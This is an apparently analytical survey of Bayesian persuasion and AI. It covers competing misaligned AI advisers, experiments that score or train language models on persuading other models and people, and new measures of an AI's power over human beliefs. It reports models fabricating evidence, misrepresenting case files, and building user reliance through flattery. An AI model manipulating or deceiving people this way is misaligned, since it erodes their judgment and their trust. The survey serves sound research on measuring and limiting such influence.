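The table gives the company's share of all patients. Whatever its rival does, the company sells more by staying silent, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximize their joint sales, they would both reveal the truth. Among patients who always buy, the share who get an effective drug would rise from 20 to 36 percent.

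Neither company can test the other's drug. If both could, full revelation would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if, whatever the other senders reveal, each sender can add exactly the information needed to reach any more informative result that all of them could produce together. They prove that a setting has this property if and only if collusion is never more informative than competition, whatever the senders want. In such a setting, if collusion did reveal more, at least one sender would prefer the collusive result and could produce it alone.

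Competition could still leave the receiver worse off under the theorem, because colluding senders might reveal different facts, neither more nor fewer, that are more useful to her. The theorem also assumes that information is free, that senders act simultaneously and that nobody can obscure a rival's evidence with useless messages. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that a receiver can be worse off with more senders when disclosing verifiable information is costly. When senders take turns, each may stay quiet to avoid provoking the others into revealing more. But in a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total than a single sender did.

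### Several misaligned advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a market of AI models. Each provider commits to how its model will respond in conversation, as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user knows how the models behave, questions them all and then acts. The benchmark is how well she would do with a single, perfectly aligned adviser.

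No provider needs to share her aims, but some weighted average of their aims must come close. If $u$ is the user's payoff and $U_i$ is provider $i$'s, there must be weights $w_i\ge 0$ that add to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,\omega)+c-u(a,\omega)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action }a\text{ and state }\omega .$$

The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the providers' payoffs. In one example, a doctor consults several medical models, and each model's objective combines good treatment with a bias toward its own sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors a model, these biases cancel out in the average.

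Collina and colleagues prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an aligned adviser could teach the user which action is best, then in every equilibrium she gets at least the aligned adviser's payoff minus $2\varepsilon$. Suppose one provider switches to the aligned adviser's way of conversing. The user then learns her best action, whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise. That average tracks the user's payoff to within $\varepsilon$ both before and after the switch, so her equilibrium payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the aligned adviser's.

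The providers must take account of one another. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant and 1 for convicting an innocent one. The defense lawyer gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant and 1 for acquitting a guilty one, so the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer acts as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defense lawyer gets all of the innocent and half of the guilty acquitted. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as she would get with no information, whereas in equilibrium she would get 2.

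The convex-hull condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the original courtroom example, one lawyer always wants a conviction and the other always wants an acquittal. Neither payoff depends on guilt, so no weighted average of them does, and the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The theorem then guarantees the judge nothing, although under Gentzkow and Kamenica's assumptions she learns for certain whether the defendant is guilty.

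Collina and colleagues also prove the $2\varepsilon$ result for a user who evaluates all the models and then picks one to use. This version does not require an aligned adviser to be able to teach her the best action. A third version covers a user who reports her expectations honestly and sometimes makes mistakes in choosing, but its guarantee may require extremely long conversations. With two actions and a 10 percent chance of failure, the formula requires about 60 trillion rounds to ensure that her estimate of each action's payoff is within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem does not prove this.

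### Evidence for the convex-hull condition

One way to meet the condition is to use many models that are right on average and have independent errors. For ten actions and ten states, the formula in Collina and colleagues gives about 1,660 models as the number needed to achieve an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 with 95 percent probability. Models trained on similar data probably share some errors, which averaging would not remove. Carefully chosen weights might do better than the simple average used in this calculation.

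Collina and colleagues tested how well weighted combinations of advisers can match a person's judgments. A language model with one prompt stood in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and the same model with 100 rewordings of that prompt stood in for the advisers. The best weighted combination had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single adviser. When they used 100 prompts to predict people's average movie ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent, though an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. On opinion-poll questions, combinations of up to nine language models matched individual people's answers better than any one model did.

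These results suggest that a mixture of models can be much closer to a person's values than any single model. However, they measure average error, while the theorem requires the error to be small for every action and state. A mixture that fits most movies well could still be far off on a few, and the theorem's $\varepsilon$ depends on the largest error.

A separate simulation tested the theorem's conclusion on three tables of payoffs, with up to five or six advisers. The user's payoff in her worst equilibrium was never below the predicted minimum and was usually above it. Adding advisers tended to raise this worst-case payoff, and going from one adviser to two improved it significantly in most cases.

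Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes users draw correct conclusions from everything they hear and all have the same aims. They also expect commitment to become a less realistic assumption as AI agents retain more memory and change over time.

### Whether advisers would reach an equilibrium

The guarantee also depends on the providers finding an equilibrium, which may be very hard. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) study senders who choose their signals simultaneously and send their messages independently. A single sender can find his best signal with a linear program. A sender with a rival has to design one signal that works for many different beliefs, because the receiver's belief also depends on the rival's message. Hossain and colleagues prove that finding the best response to even one rival, or getting very close to it, is NP-hard,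 so no known efficient method works in every case.

Even with two senders, two states and four actions, finding an equilibrium can be at least as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game, for which no efficient method is known. This can happen when the senders have many possible messages and the receiver is sometimes indifferent between actions.

When the receiver has a single best action in each state and the senders have enough messages, one easily found equilibrium is for the senders to jointly reveal that action. With four senders and 1,000 possible actions, ten messages each are enough. Hossain and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the senders' payoffs in 1,250 randomly generated problems, then used them to search for local equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its signal. The senders typically did better at these equilibria than under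 full revelation, which means that the receiver, who had one best action in each state, sometimes took a worse one.

Collina and colleagues' guarantee does not cover local equilibria. Their proof compares each provider's payoff with its payoff from switching fully to the aligned adviser's behavior. A company that improves its model through small adjustments might never try that switch, even if switching would be profitable.

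## Language models scored by persuasion gain

Several research groups have had language models play the sender and the receiver. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) scored models by their persuasion gain, which is how much more a sender gets than it would from an uninformed receiver. The highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-R1, moved another model's opinion by an average of 1.27 points on a seven-point scale. The average opinion of a receiver who followed Bayes' rule might not have moved at all, so it is unclear how closely this score corresponds to the gain defined in the theory.

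### Seven points from opposition to support

Cheng and You took claims from four collections of human arguments, including the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and the website debate.org. One claim is that seatbelt laws are really about ticket revenue. The sender model receives a claim and an instruction to argue for it. The receiver, a small open model (Llama 3.1 8B), reports its stance from 1 (complete opposition) to 7 (complete support) before and after reading the argument. The score is the average change over 475 claims, although an appendix gives the number as 375. The longer version has three rounds, with questions from the receiver along the way.

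| Sender (all released in 2024 or early 2025) | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You describe 1.27 points as 18 percent of the scale, dividing by 7. A scale from 1 to 7 spans six points, so 21 percent is more accurate. They also conclude that larger models persuade better. The table supports this for the strongest models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did hardly better than the 8-billion one. Models released since may well score higher.

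They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it whenever the receiver's stance increased. Its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The training used only one receiver, but the improvement carried over to two others. The next table gives the one-round gain followed by the three-round gain, using PPO, the better known of their two training methods.

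| Sender | Llama 3.1 8B as receiver | Mistral 7B as receiver | Qwen2.5 7B as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | −0.01, 0.21 | 1.21, 1.34 | 0.61, 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 0.03, 0.38 | 1.45, 1.67 | 0.71, 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23, 1.27 | 1.48, 1.81 | 0.71, 1.06 |

The choice of receiver affects persuasion gain at least as much as the choice of sender. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model gained more against Mistral than DeepSeek-R1 did against Llama. With a single round and Qwen as the receiver, the small trained model tied with DeepSeek-R1. The score therefore describes a sender and receiver together, and quoting it for the sender alone omits the receiver's effect.

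To check that Llama was a sensible stand-in for a reader, Cheng and You asked 45 people to rate its responses to DeepSeek-R1. Across 149 ratings, they judged that Llama's stance had moved in a reasonable direction 77 percent of the time after the first round and 85 percent after the third, and they rated the reasonableness of the size of the change at about 5 out of 7. This is decent evidence that the receiver behaves plausibly, but plausible changes can still be much larger or smaller than Bayes' rule implies.

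### What a Bayesian receiver would have scored

Suppose the receiver's stance is a straight-line function of its belief $\mu$ that the claim is true, running from 1 at $\mu=0$ to 7 at $\mu=1$. Its beliefs must average to its prior $\mu_0$, so the expected stance after any signal is

$$\mathbb{E}[1+6\mu]=1+6\,\mathbb{E}[\mu]=1+6\mu_0 ,$$

which is the stance it started with. Every sender's expected gain is then zero, however skilled he is. On this reading, DeepSeek-R1's 1.27 points mean that the receiver's average belief rose by 0.21, which Bayes plausibility rules out.

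Rounding to the nearest point could explain average gains of less than one point, but not DeepSeek-R1's 1.27 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.04. The scale has only whole numbers, so the receiver has to round, and its stance is not a linear function of its belief. A sender can exploit this as the prosecutor exploits the judge's threshold. But if the receiver rounds to the nearest point, the concave closure is always less than one point above its initial stance. Extra rounds of persuasion don't raise that limit, because a Bayesian's final beliefs still average to the prior.

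A sender could gain more if the receiver's stance responded more sharply to belief. For a receiver with a prior of 0.3, the largest possible gain is 0 if the stance follows belief exactly, 0.3 if the receiver rounds, and 3.6 if the receiver jumps from complete opposition to complete support at a belief of 0.5. These are worked examples, not published results. Cheng and You define the optimal gain but report no value for it, so readers cannot tell whether 1.27 is most of what a sender could have achieved, a small part of it, or more than the theory permits.

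The receiver may also depart from Bayes' rule, as people do, or it may have started out too skeptical of claims backed by good arguments. In the second case, even an honest sender would raise the receiver's average belief.

The biggest difference from the theory is that nothing connects the sender's messages to a state. According to its prompt, the sender knows the truth or has evidence about it, but the prompt supplies only the claim and an instruction to argue for it, whatever the claim is. The sender is like a prosecutor who calls every defendant guilty, and a judge who knew that would learn only from points she could check. The receiver's prompt, however, describes the sender as using information objectively. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1 argued that society treats physical violence too harshly compared with other harms, and cited a 2017 university study and a 150 percent increase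 in suicide risk. Its prompt contained no such evidence, so these details came from the model itself, and the receiver moved closer to full agreement.

The paper's formula for the baseline also needs correcting. As printed, it takes the sender's highest payoff over all the receiver's actions. That baseline would always be 7, so a positive gain would be impossible. The reported gains only make sense if they are measured from the receiver's first stance.

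Cheng and You also asked whether stronger models release information strategically. In theory, the information a message releases is its mutual information with the state, given the conversation so far. They instead measured how similar a sender's messages were to one another, and found that larger models' messages became less alike from round to round. A sender could produce that result by making a new irrelevant point each time, so low similarity is weak evidence of information. They also found larger gains when the receiver was already moderately or strongly inclined to accept the claim, which they consider consistent with the theory. For the judge, however, the gain grows until the prior reaches her threshold and then drops to zero, and the study did not estimate the receiver's thresholds.

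### The courtroom in ordinary language

Using a problem with a known solution avoids much of this difficulty. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models the case of the prosecutor and the judge, in which the prosecutor's best possible conviction rate is 60 percent. They also gave the models a case about a professor who writes recommendation letters and one about police who announce where they will patrol.

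In the courtroom setup, the state is a written case file with one decisive piece of evidence and two ambiguous ones. The prosecutor model writes a statement to the judge model and may hide or misrepresent what is in the file. Both are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with fixed weights. Only a short instruction in each model's prompt changes, such as one asking for a positive tone.

1. Each side starts with one instruction, and the researchers estimate the payoffs by running cases.
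2. A language model proposes a better instruction for each side, given what the other side is doing.
3. The new instructions join the pool, and the program recalculates how often each side should use each one.
4. The search stops when neither side can find an improvement.

The program imitates commitment by writing the prosecutor's instructions and their probabilities into the judge's prompt. It also penalizes the prosecutor for statements that the judge would do better to ignore, and this penalty serves as the obedience condition.

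In the simplest version, another model reads each statement and reduces it to "guilty" or "innocent" so the result can be compared with the theory. Li and colleagues report that the models came close to the known solutions. They measure the remaining distance by exploitability, which is how much the players could still gain by switching to their best responses. It fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds of search. If that is on the same scale as the courtroom payoffs, it is a sixth of the prosecutor's gain of 0.6, so the match is good but far from exact. Leaving the statements as free text made performance slightly worse.

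Removing the commitment text from the judge's prompt barely changed how often the prosecutor lied, while removing the obedience penalty changed it a lot. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender who plays repeatedly has to protect his reputation anyway. If so, the judge's experience with the prosecutor limited lying far more than the announced commitment did.

The models' safety training also affected the results. The standard models learned to report guilty defendants truthfully every time, as the best signal requires, but their honesty fluctuated during the search. A version of Llama without this training did not show these fluctuations, but it also did not always reach the best level of honesty. When the same judge could remember earlier cases, the prosecutor tried lying more, the judge retaliated, and the prosecutor settled on a fairly low rate of lying.

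*Information Bargaining* (2025) screened five models for an experiment by testing them on 62 persuasion problems with clear theoretical answers. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave answers close enough to the theory to qualify. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A low score in a persuasion experiment may therefore reflect a model's failure to solve the problem, even when the problem gives the sender a great deal of power.

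### Changing the prior with a slogan

The standard model takes the receiver's prior as given. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) lets the sender influence it through framing, which is wording that does not depend on the state, such as a clothing brand's slogan. The frame sets the prior in a way that need not follow Bayes' rule. The sender then uses an ordinary signal, and the receiver responds to it as a Bayesian.

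If the prosecutor could use a frame to raise the judge's prior from 0.3 to 0.5, he would need no investigation. Dütting and colleagues prove more generally that when a sender cares only about the receiver's action and can induce any prior, his best plan is to induce one at which she already prefers the action he wants, and then reveal nothing.

They also find that framing is risky when the signal is fixed. Suppose the prosecutor has committed to the investigation that is best for a prior of 0.3, but his wording gives the judge a prior of 0.299. She acquits everyone. If he can redesign the investigation for the new prior, he still convicts 59.9 percent. In general, when only the frame varies, the sender's payoff can jump, and finding even an approximately best prior is NP-hard. When the sender chooses the frame and the signal together, small errors in estimating the prior reduce the payoff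 only slightly.

The experiment uses an invented outdoor brand, Himalaya, that wants to sell to fashion-conscious shoppers. Each product is either chic or functional, and either durable or not. A language model writes a slogan and a short description. GPT-5.2 then estimates what a shopper would believe after reading them, and a standard solver calculates how the brand can best use discounts as signals to a shopper with that belief. Another model call checks the text for false claims and rates its factual accuracy. The score is the brand's expected payoff multiplied by this rating, and the writing model receives it as feedback.

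To test the estimates, Dütting and colleagues asked 55 people to read the slogan and description of a real Patagonia line and then compare the four possible product types in pairs. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the beliefs the researchers inferred from these answers. Claude Sonnet 4's were further off but ranked the types in the same order.

Both models improved on the Patagonia text for this audience, and Claude Sonnet 4, with the slogan "City Sharp. Mountain Ready.", did better than GPT-5.2. Neither reached the theoretical maximum, which assumes that words can induce any belief. Showing that maximum on the same chart is a clear advantage over Cheng and You's scores. But the study observed no real purchase decisions. It calculated the payoffs by assuming that shoppers update their beliefs perfectly after reading the slogan, and even the true proportions of product types came from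 a language model.

### A persuader that states its own odds of lying

In conversation, the receiver rarely knows the sender's rule in advance. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader describes the rule in the message itself. It might tell a car buyer to assume an 80 percent chance that it would lie if the car were bad. The buyer can then apply Bayes' rule to the persuader's praise for the car.

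A buyer with a prior of 0.4 declines if the seller sets the odds at 80 percent, because his belief rises only to 0.45. If the seller sets them at two-thirds, the buyer's belief rises to 0.5 and he buys. He et al. choose the odds this way, to persuade as often as possible while keeping acceptance worthwhile for the receiver.

However, nothing in the experiment as described makes the persuader keep to its stated odds. A seller who has said "two-thirds" can still praise every bad car, so the announcement is cheap talk and would not persuade a fully rational buyer. The experiment therefore shows how willing receivers are to believe what a persuader says about its own honesty.

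DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, tried to persuade receivers in 1,000 scenarios. The receivers were also language models, and their prompts explained Bayesian persuasion. They accepted very often, as the table shows.

| Persuader's method | Prior and payoffs supplied | Worked out from the story |
|---|---|---|
| States its odds and shows the calculation | 98% | 89% |
| States its odds in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
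| Uses emotional appeals and other rhetoric | 38% | 74% |
| Follows simple instructions | 21% | 62% |

These are acceptance rates, so they include receivers that would have accepted without any message. The explanation in the receivers' prompts also helped. In an earlier run of 100 scenarios with the prior and payoffs supplied, showing the calculation beat simple instructions by 57 percentage points against receivers that had the explanation and by 24 points against receivers that did not. Small receivers tended to accept almost anything. Training helped weak persuaders. The acceptance rate for a model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 51 to 95 percent after it was trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3.1's successful messages.

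He and colleagues tested whether receivers followed the arithmetic, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver. Correct calculations persuaded 80 percent of informed receivers, wrong ones persuaded 56 percent, and similar-looking calculations that were irrelevant to the decision persuaded 75 percent. The receivers evidently spotted some errors. But the 5-point gap between relevant and irrelevant calculations could easily be chance in a test of 100 scenarios, so much of the effect may come from the appearance of mathematics.

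Another test tripled the receiver's loss from a bad outcome. Acceptance fell from 96 to 31 percent when the persuader showed its calculations, but only from 58 to 50 percent when it used everyday language. The larger drop is what one would expect from a receiver that weighs the risk. He et al. suggest that natural language makes receivers update their beliefs more strongly. A simpler possibility is that the receivers given everyday language took little account of the stakes.

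In the same study, 25 AI researchers compared messages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the messages with stated odds 63 percent of the time, and in their comments they credited the calculations with "a sense of authority". However, they were judging the messages and had no decision of their own to make.

### People and a rational target

Studies of real opinion change usually ask people what they believe before and after they talk to a model. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Hackenburg and colleagues among the evidence that such conversations can change views on policy. A before-and-after score measures the effect of everything the model did, whether it supplied facts, repeated familiar arguments or flattered the listener, so it is closer to the persuasion rate than to the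 persuasion value.

Moore and colleagues ran the same game with a programmed target and with human targets to separate information from other kinds of influence. The persuader wants the target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, and the target knows only five. If the target learns two particular facts, it chooses the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it chooses a different one. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold the rest.

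The programmed target changes its choice only when new facts make another proposal better by its own values. It answers questions truthfully and accepts whatever the persuader tells it as true. It is more naive than a Bayesian receiver because it draws no conclusions from what the persuader leaves out. Telling it the right two facts always succeeds, so the maximum success rate is essentially 100 percent, and anyone can compare a persuader with that maximum.

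The persuaders were people and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3. They could see what the target knew and valued in half of the conditions, and had to find out by asking in the others.

| Target | o3, target's mind shown | o3, hidden | People, target's mind shown | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed target | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
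| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the programmed target, o3 did much better than people when it could see the target's values and much worse when it had to ask about them. In the hidden condition, it asked fewer questions than people did and then revealed about five facts per game, twice as many as they did. This weakness nearly disappeared when the targets were real people. When those targets had assigned values, o3 asked almost nothing and still succeeded in half of the hidden games. Its lead over human persuaders in the hidden games could be due to chance, but its lead when it could see the target's values is statistically significant in both experiments with people. The 94 percent is rough because only 18 games remained after Moore and colleagues excluded targets whose first choice did not fit their values.

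They then calculated what the programmed target would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the hidden games with assigned values, the facts that o3 revealed would have persuaded the programmed target 2 percent of the time, but o3 persuaded 51 percent of people. For human persuaders, the figures were 2 and 34 percent.

People didn't choose badly, which suggests that they didn't fall for rhetoric. In 61 percent of games with assigned values, the person and the programmed target made the same choice. In another 20 percent the two choices were equally good on the facts revealed, and in the remaining 19 percent the person's choice was better once all the facts were counted. Part of the gap between people and the programmed target comes from how ties are handled. The persuasion model assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants, while the programmed target sticks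 with its first choice. People may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. They also volunteered what they knew and cared about, so o3 had less need to ask questions, which it did poorly.

Moore and colleagues think that when the targets had their own values, persuaders probably also changed how much the targets cared about each effect of a policy. The Bayesian persuasion model can't represent this change because it holds the receiver's payoffs fixed. A test that used only the programmed target in the hidden condition would have ranked o3 well below an ordinary person, although o3 did at least as well as human persuaders when the targets were people.

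## Adding a belief term to measures of AI power

The car seller scored the same on all three AI power measures whether she won over 54 percent of buyers with her first, suboptimal inspection or with a rebate. To distinguish the two cases, a measure could include a term for how much less she would achieve if her messages carried no information. For a sender who can influence the judge only through the investigation, this term equals 0.125, the average persuasion gain from earlier. No published measure of AI power appears to include such a term, so the one below is new and its figures are worked examples.

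### What an agent loses by saying nothing

Take an agent that can commit to a signal and may also have other actions. For each goal $R$ it might have, let $V^{\text{speak}}_R$ be the highest expected payoff it can reach with any of its actions and any signal. Let $V^{\text{silent}}_R$ be the highest it can reach with the same actions when its messages must reveal nothing about the state. The belief term is the average difference over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of goals:

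$$B=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^{\text{speak}}_R-V^{\text{silent}}_R\big].$$

The term is never negative, because an agent that can choose any signal can also choose one that carries no information. The table applies the term to agents with different powers over the judge, using the same distribution of goals as before. Payoffs are relative to acquitting everyone, and the agent is assumed to know who is guilty when it acts.

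| The agent's other means | Average value with any signal | Average value with empty messages | Belief term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| A 40% chance of dictating the verdict | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Dictating every verdict | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Lowering the judge's standard of proof to 0.4 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.158 |

An agent that can dictate every verdict has a belief term of zero, even if it could also persuade the judge, because persuasion would gain it nothing extra. To measure how persuasive an agent is, we therefore need to calculate the term as if the agent had no other ways to influence the verdict. Including those other ways measures how much its persuasion matters.

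The last row has the opposite problem. Lowering the standard of proof has no effect by itself, because the judge's prior of 0.3 is still too low for a conviction. Combined with a signal, it raises the average value from 0.125 to 0.158. The belief term credits all 0.158 to messages, although 0.033 of it depends on the lower standard. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing joint gains averages each means' contribution over the two orders in which the agent could acquire them. It would credit about 0.142 to messages and 0.017 to the lower standard.

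### Counting the same influence twice

It would be a mistake to add this term to POWER as Turner and colleagues define it, because POWER's transition function already includes how people respond to the agent. The seller's best inspection raises her chance of a sale to 80 percent, from 54 percent with the first inspection, which gives her a POWER of 0.633. Without any inspection, her POWER is 0.5. The belief term is the difference, 0.133. Adding it to 0.633 would give her 0.767, more than the 0.667 of someone who can force the sale.

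The belief term is therefore part of POWER, and a report could list it on a separate line. Adding it to another figure is correct only if that figure comes from a model in which buyers ignore inspections. The seller then starts from 0.5, and the total is 0.633.

A transition function can also get the human's response wrong. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos 2021) extends a simplified version of POWER to several players. It fixes the other players' strategies, finds the best reward a player can then get under each possible goal, and averages those rewards over the goals. In the courtroom example, the judge's strategy is a rule for what she does after each report. If she always convicts after a "guilty" report, an agent can produce that report whenever it likes, and its average value is 0.25, the same as for dictating verdicts. If she ignores reports, the average is 0. The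 figure of 0.125 appears only if she changes her rule when the agent changes its signal. To include persuasion correctly in POWER, a modeler should therefore treat the choice of signal as the agent's action, as the car example did.

Scores for several agents can also add up to more than the total payoff available. Suppose the prosecutor gets a point for a conviction, the defense lawyer gets a point for an acquittal, and each can order any test. When neither reveals anything, the prosecutor could get 0.6 and the defense lawyer already gets 1, for a total of 1.6. When both reveal everything, the most they can get is 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to the one point available. Stavrianos proves that in games with a fixed total payoff, the players' POWER adds up to that total only when each is already making a best response to the others. Otherwise, a player's mistake is counted twice, because she could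 correct it and her opponents could exploit it.

When both lawyers reveal everything, each also has a belief term of zero, because if one stopped, the judge would still learn the truth from the other. If both stopped, 30 percent of her verdicts would change. A developer that scored each copy of an AI model separately could likewise get zeros, even if the copies together determined what people believed. In that case the developer would have to calculate the term for the whole group.

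### Empowerment depends on the reader

To calculate empowerment, one chooses how often the agent takes each action, assuming that this choice does not change what each action does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues satisfy this assumption by fixing the policy of the other agent, a robot, and averaging over its actions. A message to a Bayesian receiver violates the assumption because its effect depends on how often the sender uses it in each state.

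Suppose the prosecutor can send "guilty" or "innocent". If the judge takes each message at face value, he has 1 bit of empowerment over her verdict, which he reaches by choosing between the messages at random with equal probability. But a judge who knows he is doing this learns nothing from the messages and acquits everyone, so they no longer affect her verdict.

| How the judge reads messages | What the agent chooses | Empowerment over the verdict |
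|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | A message | 0 bits |
| Takes them at face value | A message | 1 bit |
| Knows the signal and follows Bayes' rule | A message, regardless of guilt | 0 bits |
| Knows the signal and follows Bayes' rule | A signal | 0.41 bits |

The capacity is undefined until the modeler specifies how the judge interprets messages. The last row avoids this problem because her response to each signal is fixed, even though her response to each message is not. The agent can then produce any conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent, so the capacity is 0.41 bits. With the stricter judge, who convicts only when her belief in guilt reaches 0.9, the capacity is 0.20 bits.

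*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats communication as an extension of an agent's actions and allows empowerment to include influence that passes through other agents. In its simplest case, two agents exchange messages, and both maximize their empowerment by picking messages uniformly at random. This suits agents that react mechanically to each message, but a Bayesian would have no reason to react to random ones. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents. It describes a version in which a "sensor" picks out the parts of the future that the agent wants to control. A modeler could define the sensor to pick out someone's beliefs, but the measure would then count how many different beliefs the agent could produce, whether or not those beliefs changed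 what the person did.

The closest published term comes from van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. Their version of transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's action to another agent's next action:

$$\mathcal{E}^{k\to j}(s_t)=\max_{\omega^k}\; I\big(a^j_{t+1};\,a^k_t \mid s_t\big).$$

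Here $\omega^k$ is a hypothetical policy for agent $k$, so the formula measures how much $k$ could influence $j$, whether or not it does. An earlier version by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani measured influence on what $j$ senses. Van der Heiden and colleagues measure influence on $j$'s action instead, because that influence must pass through $j$'s own senses and decisions. They add the term to the reward of agents that learn to cooperate, so that each agent stays responsive when its partners change their behavior. The agents earned higher rewards sooner and succeeded more often in three tasks, including one with a speaker and a listener.

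Transfer empowerment does not show whether the second agent responded to information, payment or physical force, and it does not measure whether the response benefits anyone. Van der Heiden and colleagues can accept these limits because their agents share a task reward that penalizes bad responses, but a measure of an AI system's power over people has no such safeguard.

Other papers come close. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a 2021 companion to multi-agent POWER, measures a player's effect on any chosen numerical outcome. That outcome could be the judge's belief, but if the measure compares averages, it will always be zero for a Bayesian judge. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives the standard formula for empowerment and discusses how people with social power can shape the information available to others. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment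 and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) uses Bayesian persuasion to guide AI decisions toward human goals, but with humans as senders and AI systems as receivers.

### Influence through compliance

Oberman's August 2026 model of AI advice concerns a different kind of influence. In his example, someone asks an AI for driving directions and at first checks them. They are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows every turn and cannot work out the route alone. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the advice.

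In each round, she does what the AI recommends with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

The rate $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high $\eta$. They are slightly less useful, so they lower the AI's approval now, but a reliant user rates every later answer higher. Suppose such a message lowers approval by 0.1 points and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance, and full reliance adds 1 point per round. If reliance never fades, the AI gains from building it once its discount rate $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. At 0.45, the AI always gives its most useful answers. At 0.55, it sends reliance-building messages for two rounds, raising reliance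 from 0 to 0.19, and then stops.

Oberman measures the person's power by what she can guarantee for each goal, whatever the AI says. Suppose a task is worth 1 per round if she does it, and she would always do it on her own. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, an AI could steer her away from it 60 percent of the time, so she can guarantee only 0.4. Her guarantee is still 0.4 if the AI always recommends the task and she loses nothing, because she could not resist if the advice changed. He finds that a fixed cap on reliance limits the loss of this guarantee, and that frequent enough memory resets remove the AI's incentive to build reliance. He also finds that neither measure undoes past steering, and that a check made only at launch provides no useful limit.

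The AI's own power is its displacement, the largest change it can make to the probabilities of outcomes. The prosecutor's displacement is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the judge acquitted by default but obeyed 60 percent of recommendations without thinking, even though such a judge is very different from one who weighs the evidence.

| | Judge who follows Bayes' rule | Judge who obeys 60% of the time |
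|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gain from convicting everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gain from convicting only the guilty | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gain from convicting only the innocent | 0 | 0.42 |
| Average gain over all goals | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Correct verdicts in the worst case | 70% | 28% |

The obedient judge is easier to lead into convicting innocent people and harder to help reach correct verdicts. An adviser who wants correct verdicts can bring the other judge to 100 percent accuracy, but the obedient judge ignores him 40 percent of the time and reaches only 88 percent. Displacement doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the size of the largest change the adviser can make, not on which changes he can make.

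Oberman deliberately leaves out people who reason from what the AI tells them. His example is a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. The AI has influenced her although she did not obey it. In his model, the AI has no influence when $\varepsilon=0$, yet the judge who follows Bayes' rule never obeys blindly and can still be persuaded 60 percent of the time. Oberman shows that someone who can use the content of messages can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't. Whether that person's guarantee always falls as reliance grows is an open question.

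The belief term is also incomplete here because it describes a receiver at one moment. A score calculated at launch would miss any later growth in her trust. A full account of an AI adviser needs both kinds of influence, because the same person may check the reasoning in one answer and follow the next without checking.

### Oberman's four conditions

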